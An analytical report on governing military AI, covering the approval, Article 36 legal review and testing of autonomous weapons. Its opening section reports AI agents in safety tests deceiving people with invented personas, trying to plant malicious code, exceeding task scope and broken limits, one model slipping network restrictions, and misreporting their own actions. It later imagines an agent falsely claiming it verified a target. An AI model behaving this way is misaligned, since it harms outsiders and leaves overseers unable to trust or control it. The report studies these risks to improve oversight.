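The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour later that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found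 no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs were not independent, because that agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The results therefore don't show that Mythos 5 misbehaves in a fifth of all cases.

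AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence in looking for other ways to complete a hard task. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible to complete within its intended scope. But some agents exceeded that scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave real organisations alone, because it had not thought that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. Explicit limits are worth stating, although the OpenAI agents broke one they had been given.

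AI companies also deliberately train models to persist, because customers dislike agents that give up. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had improved on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. But in internal tests it sometimes continued without asking the user's permission and turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also described its actions less reliably. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

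OpenAI has yet to find out what caused the decline, so it is too early to blame the training against laziness. But the case casts doubt on the hope that unwanted behaviour will disappear as models get better, as do AISI's simulated tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in those tests the model was more likely than its two predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers.

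### How much of this applies to armed forces

None of these agents controlled a weapon. A small recognition model that steers a drone only processes images, so it cannot invent a false identity or organise other drones. The 2026 incidents are therefore very weak evidence about such drones, for which incomplete objectives and badly learned goals are greater risks.

The incidents are much more relevant to military agents. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to share the weaknesses of other AI, and an obvious reason is that armed forces buy from the same companies. Anthropic supplies AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The company has also fallen out with the Pentagon because it insists the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

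Agents are also more common in the American forces than the few public accounts suggest. The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, reports that more than 1.6 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, in its first six months and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Many of these agents presumably do office work.

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department promises rigorous testing and says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", which would make it a decision-support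 system.

This division of labour may not last. A revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 and not released to the public, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV. The document also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight.

Even if people continue to make every decision, an agent can mislead them about the facts. Suppose an officer tells an agent to confirm from two separate sources that the enemy is using a building. One source is unavailable, but the agent reports that it checked both. The commander then approves a strike that he would have refused if he had known the truth, even though the agent neither chose the target nor carried out the strike. In a system like Agent Network, the commander sees the options but may never see the steps behind them, so the inaccurate reports that OpenAI found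 in GPT-6.1 Astra may matter more than a tendency to stray from its task.

One fair objection is that the incidents came from artificial conditions. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous computer-security work. It says that companies do not offer the models to the public in this form. The tasks were about breaking into computers, so it is less surprising that the agents did so. AISI also could not establish how far its agents took the exercise for fiction, and it is difficult to determine whether models behave differently under test. A military agent might work on a closed network with a few approved tools, and it might not use a general-purpose model. EdgeRunner AI, an American start-up, had former operators train its agent on actual military tasks, according to Defense One's *Startup debuts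 agentic AI assistant for war* (2026).

The objection is a good reason not to apply the rates from these tests to fielded systems, but a less convincing reason to expect no trouble at all. The filters that AISI switched off exist mainly to stop people from misusing a model for cyberattacks, and an army that wants an agent for cyberattacks must also do without them. Some incidents also happened despite restrictions. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents from each other. On 20 September 2026, another of its research models, which was supposed to be offline, got past the network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint.

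Hard and impossible tasks are also normal in war. Orders rest on outdated information, communications fail, and a unit may have to find a target that left yesterday. An agent that looks for another route whenever the approved one is blocked would have many opportunities to do so. A closed network would protect outsiders from the agent, but it could still damage the systems inside, which are the ones an army most needs.

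Some military projects require the conditions that objectors call artificial. US Army Cyber Command is seeking agents that can enter an enemy network, copy themselves onto nearby devices and then erase themselves, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), which draws on documents obtained by The Intercept. According to the project page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". The agents should also report back as little as possible to avoid detection, so their operators would have few chances to notice if one strayed into a water utility on the way to its target. Nobody outside the project knows whether a working version exists, and the command did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

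## Deciding which systems need approval, and reviewing them

US Army Cyber Command's agents could do serious damage without needing approval under the best-known American policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, excludes cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, explained that other policies already governed them, according to DefenseScoop (2023). As a result, an agent that breaks into networks can face different procedures from one that steers a missile, even if both are built on the same model.

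Anyone drafting an approval rule has to start by deciding which systems it covers. Those systems then normally face a legal review, in which lawyers ask whether there is any lawful way to use them. In the United States, some weapons also face a policy review, in which senior officials decide whether the armed forces should have them.

### Three ways to draw the line

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, defines lethal autonomous weapon systems by function. Such a system is a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", even if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand.

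The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript from the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A United Nations transcript of the meeting records several understandings that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated shortly before the adoption. The words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation, so it depends on what a system can do. The group did not adopt proposals to make it depend on a system's purpose or primary function.

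Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons as semi-autonomous or autonomous by how much the operator does. Autonomous weapons that an operator can stop before they cause unacceptable damage form a subcategory called operator-supervised. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that these categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A weapon with hand-written rules and a weapon with a neural network can therefore fall into the same category.

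Simmons-Edler and colleagues would look instead at how a system behaves. Under their definition, a system needs closer oversight if it meets two criteria. First, it must depend on machine learning in a way that brings particular risks, such as misidentified targets, unpredictable escalation or worse performance in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, at least one function that needs machine learning must contribute to decisions on lethal force or provide advice on them, whether or not a person supervises it.

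The three approaches give quite different answers for four typical systems.

| | CCW characterisation | Directive 3000.09 | Behaviour-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's defence gun with hand-written rules | Inside, if it has an automatic mode | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Outside |
| Loitering munition that looks for a class of vehicle with a trained model | Inside | Autonomous, needs senior review | Inside |
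| Stand-alone system that recommends targets | Outside while a person decides | Outside | Inside |
| AI agent that plans strikes | Outside while a person approves them | Outside | Inside |

A ship's defence gun such as the Phalanx meets the CCW characterisation because it can detect a missile, choose it as a target and fire. The crew may normally keep the gun in manual mode, but it still counts because it can do all three. Nor is it excluded because nobody is aboard the missile. Negotiators at one point defined "lethal" as the capacity to kill a person, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. They later dropped that sentence but kept the rule that a system still counts if its users can employ it without killing anyone.

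The directive exempts the same gun from senior review if it defends a crewed ship under an operator's supervision. Simmons-Edler and colleagues leave out weapons that follow simple written rules, including the Harpy, because they behave predictably.

Both exclusions look risky in light of the Patriot. Its software also followed written rules, and a Patriot battery guarding a base against missiles would probably qualify for the same exemption as the gun. The senior review and the behaviour-based definition would therefore both have missed a system involved in one of the best-documented sudden failures of an automated weapon. The exclusions are practical because missile defences have to be fast and armed forces have decades of experience with them, but the Patriot had already been in service for 19 years when it shot down the Tornado.

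A loitering munition that circles over an area and attacks any tank its recognition model finds is an autonomous weapon under all three approaches. The same munition is harder to classify when its operators send it against one column of tanks that they have seen. The directive and in den Bosch both distinguish a group of targets that the attackers have picked out from a class of targets within which the system chooses. But the munition could still hunt for any tank, so if capability determines the classification, it should arguably count as autonomous on every mission.

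Under the directive, whether a weapon needs senior review depends on how the armed forces intend to use it. A munition that finds its target only after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its operators use tactics that maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. If a column of tanks is moving at 40 kilometres an hour and the munition takes six minutes to arrive, the tanks may be four kilometres away by then, and the seeker will detect whatever has taken their place. In principle, an army could avoid the senior review by writing such tactics into its manual, without changing the munition.

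### The gap for decision support

Suppose a program searches drone footage and sends an officer a list of buildings to strike. The officer approves one, and an aircraft bombs it. The program itself does not engage targets, so it falls outside the CCW characterisation. Directive 3000.09 covers functions that propose targets to operators, but only when they are part of a weapon system. The program would have to pass the directive's tests if it were built into a missile launcher, but not if it ran on a server at headquarters, even if that server supplied targets to a hundred launchers. The Pentagon's Agent Network also seems to fall outside the directive, because the department says it does not autonomously select or strike targets.

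The CCW's wording closes part of this gap. The December draft refers to a "functionally integrated" combination, which suggests that the parts need not share a casing. If the server could send coordinates straight to a launcher that fires without human approval, the two together would probably qualify. But adding an "approve" button could take them out of scope, even if the officer had only two seconds to press it and no picture of the building. The draft's rules on the quality of human judgement apply only to systems already within its scope, so they would not cover a system excluded by the button.

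Simmons-Edler and colleagues avoid this problem by covering advice as well as action. Their examples include Project Maven and Lavender, an Israeli system.

An AI agent that plans strikes is harder to classify than a recommendation program because its permissions can change from day to day. An administrator who lets it send orders directly to drones may make it part of an autonomous weapon without changing its code. If it sends its orders to soldiers instead, the CCW and American definitions of autonomous weapons don't apply, because people do the shooting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ban such "AI generals" outright.

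Even the behaviour-based definition misses some agents because they give no advice on lethal force. It would miss an agent that takes another brigade's spare parts, or a cyber agent that strays into a water utility, although people might die as a result.

The definition is also very broad in other respects. A model that translates an intercepted phone call arguably contributes to a decision on lethal force, and a weather model might too. Reviewing all such software in depth would probably take far more specialists than armed forces have. The definition also refers to risks that may be found only during a careful review, so an official might need the results of a review to decide whether to order one.

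A drafter could avoid the second difficulty by relying on facts that are easier to establish. A system would need a review if it can select and attack targets without a person, if it uses a trained model to identify people, objects or places to attack, or if it is an agent that can change anything in an operational system. The depth of the review could depend on how much damage all copies could do together. Tan thinks the American definitions need an update rather than an overhaul, and a 2026 order to revise the directive gives the Pentagon a chance to update them.

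### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires states party to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The duty begins when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. "New" is usually read as new to that state, so buying a drone that another army has flown for years also triggers a review. "Means or method" is broader than the CCW characterisation. A state could reasonably treat target-recommendation software as part of a new method of warfare and review it, although the article does not settle whether the state must do so.

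The reviewer has to determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. This is sometimes easy. For example, a state that has joined the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers may not use them, however well they work. For autonomous weapons, the answer depends heavily on how the weapon performs. The December 2025 draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires, and a reviewer cannot judge that from a technical drawing.

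A lawyer reviewing a rifle needs to know its accuracy and the wounds it causes, but the soldier who carries it decides whom to shoot. In an autonomous weapon, software makes part of that decision. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object under attack, not to a category. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or an ice-cream van. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took the same view in its 1958 draft rules, which required attackers to identify each objective and to show that it belonged to a category of military importance.

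The reviewer therefore needs to know how often the weapon confuses one object with another, and in what surroundings. For the loitering munition, the file should describe the target classes, the places where the army plans to use it, the training data, and what the munition does if it loses its radio link or finds no target. It should also give the error rate for each type of surroundings. Suppose the munition made 8 errors in 400 trials, or 2 percent, with four errors in 380 farmland trials and four in 20 town trials. The error rate would be about 1 percent in farmland and 20 percent in towns, but a reviewer who saw only the average might approve the munition for both.

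With the full figures, the reviewer could approve it for farmland only. A review could also end in approval for all intended uses, a finding that any use would be unlawful, or a request for more evidence. At the CCW talks in September 2026, Mexico argued that states need reviews to establish in advance the conditions for lawful use, according to a United Nations transcript.

Such conditions help only if the person who launches the munition receives and understands them. In a 2019 CCW debate, one speaker called reviews necessary but not enough, because commanders would find it increasingly difficult to understand the systems and judge whether using them was lawful in a specific context (Digital Watch, *UN GGE on LAWS*, 2019).

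A lawful weapon may still endanger the army that owns it. Shooting down an ally by mistake does not generally violate IHL, so the Patriot could have passed a faultless legal review before it destroyed the Tornado. Lawyers also normally review one type of weapon and its effects in an attack, so they have no particular reason to ask what would happen if 10,000 copies failed on the same day, unless the failure would harm civilians.

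Nobody knows exactly how many states carry out reviews, because Article 36 does not require them to publish the results or even to announce that they have a procedure. The protocol has more than 170 parties, but only a small minority, probably a few dozen at most, have described their reviews in public. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own directives.

Turkey, which is not a party either, took a more guarded position on 4 September 2026. The text then before the CCW group used "must" in its paragraph on legal reviews, where the December draft had used "should". Turkey stated for the record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations, and that it did not accept the wording as settled customary law binding on everyone. This could matter in practice because the Turkish Kargu, a loitering munition, is already deployed, according to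 Simmons-Edler and colleagues. Turkey did not say it would leave such weapons unreviewed, but its statement does not commit it to reviewing them.

### When an update makes a weapon new

Article 36 does not mention software updates, so reviewers have to decide when a change makes an approved weapon count as new. Under the December 2025 draft, states should review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) proposes deleting the word "significant", arguing that it would invite lenient readings. Without that word, almost every retraining of a recognition model would need a review, since retraining changes how the weapon identifies targets.

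An army with ten types of weapon that it retrains every month would then need 120 reviews a year. If each review took a team of lawyers and engineers four weeks, the army would need about ten full-time teams. Without them, it would have to stop updating its weapons or stop reviewing the updates properly. Both options are bad, because an enemy will keep changing its camouflage and decoys, so the weapons will keep needing updates.

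An update that looks like a small improvement can still be dangerous. Suppose a model identifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and a retrained version identifies 960. The new version may have corrected 30 old errors and made 20 new ones. If those 20 images all show ambulances that the old version recognised, a lawyer reviewing the update would want to know, even though the overall score rose. Nobody can find such errors by inspecting the model itself, so people have to test for them.

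The American directive's more detailed rule requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. Including the environment is sensible because distribution shift can make a munition fail even if its software has not changed. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that the directive does not define a substantial change to a model or specify how often officials should re-examine a model that keeps learning.

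Two of the directive's requirements can also conflict. Before a weapon enters service, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a good requirement, since a fault that causes one munition to attack ambulances could affect every copy. However, a correction that engineers finish overnight may count as a substantial change to the algorithm, and it would have to wait for several senior officials to approve it.

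Reviewers could approve a procedure for updates along with the original weapon. The army could then install a retrained model without a new review if the model kept the same target classes and areas of use, and made no more errors than the originally approved version on any protected category, such as ambulances. Any other change would go back to the reviewers. A lawyer could object that this approves models nobody has trained yet, whereas Article 36 is about an actual weapon. The procedure would also be only as reliable as its test images. But it would let reviewers spend their time on the changes most likely to matter, and it would at least put in writing which changes count as significant.

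### Senior review in the United States

American policy requires at least a legal review. Under the Department of Defense's directive, an autonomous weapon that is not exempt also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before fielding. All three must agree each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
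| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrated with the actual controls, training and tactics |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |
| Monitoring | Not among the criteria | Arrangements exist to detect changes in environment, data and use |

The earlier review happens while designers can still change a weapon fairly cheaply. Formal development begins after the preliminary design review in most programmes, and at a decision point called Milestone B in the largest. By the later review, the department has spent most of the development money and units may be waiting for the weapon, so it is harder to refuse approval. Fielding covers any weapon the department makes available for operational use, including a prototype, so a programme office should not be able to avoid the review by sending a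 weapon to a war zone and calling it an experiment.

Officials have to verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each attack, but can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A US government paper from 2018 described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation. This flexibility makes sense in a policy that covers both missile defences and loitering munitions, but it gives these officials no standard that a weapon could clearly fail.

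The criteria also don't specifically address sudden system-wide failures. Officials must check that the design minimises the probability and consequences of failures. In doing so, a careful official might ask how many copies the forces will buy and which other weapons use the same model, but the criteria don't require this.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the armed forces intend them to act autonomously;
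- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by striking equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by striking equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Exempt weapons still need a legal review and ordinary testing, and the department's acquisition rules must require officials to document why an exemption applies. An exemption applies only while the weapon is used in a way it covers. For example, a commander would need specific approval to use a base's automatic missile-defence gun against people climbing the fence.

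The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any official who signs at either stage may request a waiver. The waiver provision covers the senior approvals and their criteria but does not mention the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, which presumably remain in force. The directive neither defines urgent need nor sets an expiry date for waivers, so a waiver granted for a crisis could remain in effect after the crisis ends.

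Congress has gradually demanded more information. By March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, three annual defence authorisation acts had imposed duties on the Secretary of Defense:

- The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive, and to explain the reasons for it.
- The act for 2025 requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.
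- The act for 2026 requires notification of any waiver.

The 2026 requirement to notify Congress of waivers is useful because a report on approvals alone could leave out the weapons that had skipped the review. But notification doesn't give Congress a veto, and a weapon may already be in use when the committees learn that its review was waived.

### Secret reviews and self-judgement

Critics object that the Pentagon reviews its own weapons in secret. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, seven years after the directive came into force. The outlet suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or every one that did had received a waiver. Programme offices may also have classified their weapons as semi-autonomous, or designed them that way to avoid a review. Because no weapon had gone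 through the review, there is little evidence of how strict it is.

In January 2023 a Pentagon official refused to tell civil society groups whether any weapon had since gone through review, saying he could not comment on individual systems. Human Rights Watch (2023), which reported the exchange, also complained that it was unclear who decides whether a weapon needs a review. The directive only partly answers this. The service or agency that wants the weapon must submit it if approval is required, and can ask a working group of officials for advice on whether it is. In practice, the service or agency appears to make the first decision on whether a weapon needs approval, even though it has a strong interest in getting the weapon quickly.

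Defenders of secrecy can reply that no outside body could be allowed to see the data that a real check would require. Error rates by terrain and target would show an enemy where to hide and what to paint on its vehicles. Other states are just as protective. The CCW's December draft encourages states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, bearing in mind national security and commercial secrets. Turkey said in September that nobody should read the final report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

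This is a strong argument against publishing test results, but a weak one against publishing how many weapons the Pentagon has reviewed, rejected or exempted, and how many waivers it has granted. The spokesperson gave a figure for reviews in 2019, and it is hard to see how an enemy could have used it. The Pentagon could also release totals while still refusing to discuss individual weapons.

Some people outside the Pentagon can see secret data as well. Members of the defence committees and their cleared staff could ask for the file on a particular weapon, including the reasons for an exemption. They may lack the expertise to judge a neural network's test results, but they could check whether the tests covered the places where the weapon is now in use. The senior officials are also somewhat independent, because they do not belong to the office developing the weapon. But they still work for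 the same Secretary of Defense, and in a war they would be under pressure to approve weapons quickly.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that states agree on common standards for validation and apply them with their own personnel, so that nobody has to reveal sensitive details. Common standards would make it harder for a reviewer to approve a weapon on little evidence, and an ally buying the weapon could ask whether it had met the standards. But each state would still judge its own weapons, and an army could cheat with little risk of discovery. The most useful safeguard may therefore be a reviewer who has access to everything and gains nothing from the purchase, such as an inspector who reports to the legislature.

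## Testing a system before it is fielded

A reviewer who can see every file still depends on the people who ran the tests. Armed forces usually test a new system in two ways. In developmental testing, engineers check whether it meets its specification while they can still change it cheaply. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use it in conditions close to war. Both follow the same steps in roughly the same order, and a mistake in an early step spoils the results of later ones.

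### From the intended use to a sample of conditions

Testers first need a written statement of what the system is for. For a loitering munition that searches for mobile rocket launchers, "finds and destroys enemy launchers" is too vague, because it doesn't specify how many launchers the munition may miss or what it should do if it finds only a bus. The developer and the tester can then disagree at the end of a trial about whether the munition failed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists broad, incomplete and untestable requirements among the main difficulties in testing autonomous systems. A better statement would limit the munition to farmland in daylight, to a circle of five kilometres and 20 minutes of searching, and to two named types of launcher. It would also specify where the munition should crash if it finds neither.

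Testers next define the envelope by listing the conditions that could affect performance and giving a range for each, such as the season, the height of the sun, the amount of jamming and the number of other large vehicles nearby. The usual mistake is to leave out a condition because nobody thought of it. When this happens, two trials with the same listed conditions often give different results. Testers should find out what differed, such as whether the road was wet in one trial, instead of averaging the results.

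Testers then choose which conditions to try. Ten conditions with four settings each give more than a million combinations (4¹⁰). Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every pair of settings instead. The 45 pairs of conditions have 16 combinations each, or 720 in total. Each trial covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen trials are enough. They would catch a model that fails on wet roads under a low sun, but might miss one that fails only if the launcher is also under a camouflage net.

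The test scenes also have to be new to the model. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, developers and testers share one set of test data, but testers keep a second set that developers never see. This withheld set shares no items with the training data and includes unfamiliar scenes. Without it, frames from one video could appear in both the training data and the test, and the model could pass because it had already seen the same scene. A gap between the two scores, such as 97 percent on the shared data and 80 percent on the withheld data, would reveal the problem.

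### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose the munition completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

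One failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so testers would need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. If the developers retrain the model to correct the failure, testers should arguably restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different model. At $50,000 for each munition destroyed, 3,000 trials would cost $150 million.

The assumption that trials are independent is easy to break. If the 3,000 trials come from 100 flights, and the light and weather on each flight determine all 30 of its results, the testers have in effect run only 100 trials. The upper bound is then 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

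Trials can also miss a rare condition that makes every munition fail. Suppose a certain pattern of light appears in 0.1 percent of trials and always causes failure. The chance that it never appears in 300 trials is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74. The rule of three still holds, since a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is well below the bound of 1 in 100. But a commander who knows only that there were no failures in 300 trials will be unprepared if that light covers the whole battlefield and every munition fails.

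The bound also applies only to the conditions that testers sampled, in the proportions in which they sampled them. If all 3,000 clean trials took place in a desert in summer, the failure rate in snow could still be 100 percent, and snow is common in a winter war. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of 20 environments would take 60,000 clean trials. No army will run that many with real munitions, so testers have to decide where failures are most likely and test there.

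### Searching for the edge

With random sampling, most trials test conditions in which the system works. The Pentagon's guidebook therefore recommends boundary search, in which software runs a simulation of the system many times and looks for conditions where its output changes rapidly.

Suppose the munition recognises 95 percent of launchers when the sun is 20 degrees above the horizon, but only 30 percent at 10 degrees. Testers try 15 degrees, then the middle of whichever half contains the drop, and so on. After four trials they know where the drop begins to within about 0.6 degrees. They also know whether performance falls steadily over the whole ten degrees or has a cliff, where it falls within half a degree.

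This search can miss a narrow range of settings where the system fails between two settings that both work, so testers still need some random trials. Its results also depend on the simulator. If the simulator renders shadows badly, the munition's performance in real flight will drop under different conditions from those the search found. Testers should therefore use the search to choose which conditions to fly in, and then confirm with real flights where performance drops.

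The guidebook also recommends failure path testing, in which testers send the system invalid data, cut its network connection or use up its memory to see whether it fails in a controlled way. For example, if the munition's camera freezes, the munition should break off its attack rather than continue towards the last object in view.

Real trials near the limits of a system's safe operation can be dangerous. A technique called runtime assurance uses simple, predictable software to monitor the trained model and take control if the system is about to do something unsafe. This lets testers explore conditions they would otherwise avoid. But they have to count every takeover as a failure of the model, and the army has to field the munition with the same protective software. Otherwise it will be less safe in use than the test results suggest.

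Testers then bring in an opposing team. Directive 3000.09 requires confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries", and the operational test manual requires attacks on the AI itself. These include data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, which gives the finished model inputs designed to cause errors. A common mistake is to give the opposing team only a few familiar decoys, perhaps the same ones the developers used in training. One sign of this is that the team almost never succeeds. A fairer trial would give the team money, several weeks and the results of its earlier attempts, as a real enemy would have. The rule of three doesn't apply here, because an enemy doesn't choose conditions at random.

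### Crews, groups and changes

Engineers can run the earlier trials, but they know the system's quirks and avoid them without thinking, so the soldiers who will use it have to take over testing before it enters service. The Department of Defense wants testers to establish whether users can predict what a system will do, including outside its expected operating conditions, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to react. If soldiers do much worse than the engineers, the controls or the training need work.

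A less obvious mistake is to fill the trial with targets. A crew that sees 20 real launchers in a morning learns to trust every alarm. The Patriot crews in Iraq had also learned to trust their system, but they encountered far more friendly aircraft than missiles. A realistic trial therefore needs many hours of civilian and friendly traffic, while testers record how often the crew approves a false alarm.

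Testers also have to try several systems together. The directive requires them to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that arises when parts or systems interact. The usual mistake is to test four drones and then buy 400. In the swarm described earlier, each neighbour follows a drone with a probability of 0.2, and one false detection diverts 1/(1 − *R*) drones on average. Testers who planted a false detection would see these results:

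| Neighbours per drone | *R* | Average number of drones diverted | 1 divided by that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | no limit | 0 |

The last column falls in a straight line and reaches zero at five neighbours, so testers could predict the sudden failure without causing it by varying the density of the swarm. A real swarm would follow the line less closely, but a rapid rise in the number of diverted drones would still be a warning. A tester who recorded only a pass or a fail might accept the first three rows, since five diverted drones out of 400 seems tolerable.

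Finally, testers have to retest after every change, and some changes are easy to overlook. A developer may compress a model to fit on a drone's computer, and the compressed version may make different mistakes. Retraining on the same data can also produce a different model. Teams tend to retest only what a change was meant to improve, so they can miss new failures in cases that used to work. They can catch more of these failures by keeping all the old trials and rerunning as many as possible automatically.

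The directive requires new tests when a system is changed after initial operational testing, to make sure the changes have not weakened critical safety features. Testers must also look for new "operating states". A munition's states might be searching, tracking, attacking and returning. If an update lets it switch from returning to searching, no earlier trial has covered that step, and the whole system may need testing again. An incident during use is another reason to retest.

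### Reliable, predictable, explainable and traceable

These four words describe different properties, and a system can have one without another. Officials often use them together as if they all meant "trustworthy".

| Property | Meaning | A system that has it | What that system lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The probability that a system performs its intended function under stated conditions for a stated time | A drone that reaches its destination on 999 flights out of 1,000 and picks its own route | Predictability, because nobody knows which villages it will cross |
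| Predictability | How well a person who knows the system and the situation can foresee what it will do | A munition whose camera always fails below −10 °C | Reliability in winter |
| Explainability | How well a person can understand why the system produced a particular output | A gun that fires at anything above a fixed speed and keeps no records | Traceability, because a week later nobody can establish what speed it measured |
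| Traceability | How fully records allow a person to reconstruct how an output came about, including the data, software version and commands | A neural network with every input and version on file | Explainability, because engineers can replay a mistake exactly without knowing why the model made it |

Testers can measure a system's reliability by counting its failures, and its predictability by asking trained operators before each trial what it will do and counting how often they are right. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban on unpredictable weapons needs a threshold. They also argue that a very unpredictable system might be acceptable if it could do almost no harm.

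Explainability is the hardest of the four to test. The Pentagon's guidebook suggests "cognitive instrumentation", which records what a system perceived and how it reached a decision. But the guidebook acknowledges that this may not make AI components understandable.

Official definitions are less clear-cut than those in the table. In the Pentagon's manual, "traceable" mainly means that the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology, which is closer to explainability. CCW negotiators had removed the four terms from an earlier draft and were still arguing about them at the session that ended on 4 September 2026. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Britain said that none of "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had a distinct legal meaning, and proposed keeping only explainability in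 one sentence. Australia could accept "predictable" and "explainable" with a qualifier such as "adequately".

Dropping traceability would be a mistake because it may be the only one of the two that engineers can provide for a neural network. A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security suggested asking states to keep operational logs that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. This rule is more useful than the word "traceable" alone because an inspector can check whether a log exists.

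### What simulation can replace

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational tests of major weapons. DOT&E credits a simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment with making adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible, because it could present realistic scenarios with a high density of threats. Simulators can also repeat a scenario exactly, change one condition at a time, run thousands of trials overnight and include situations that would kill a real crew.

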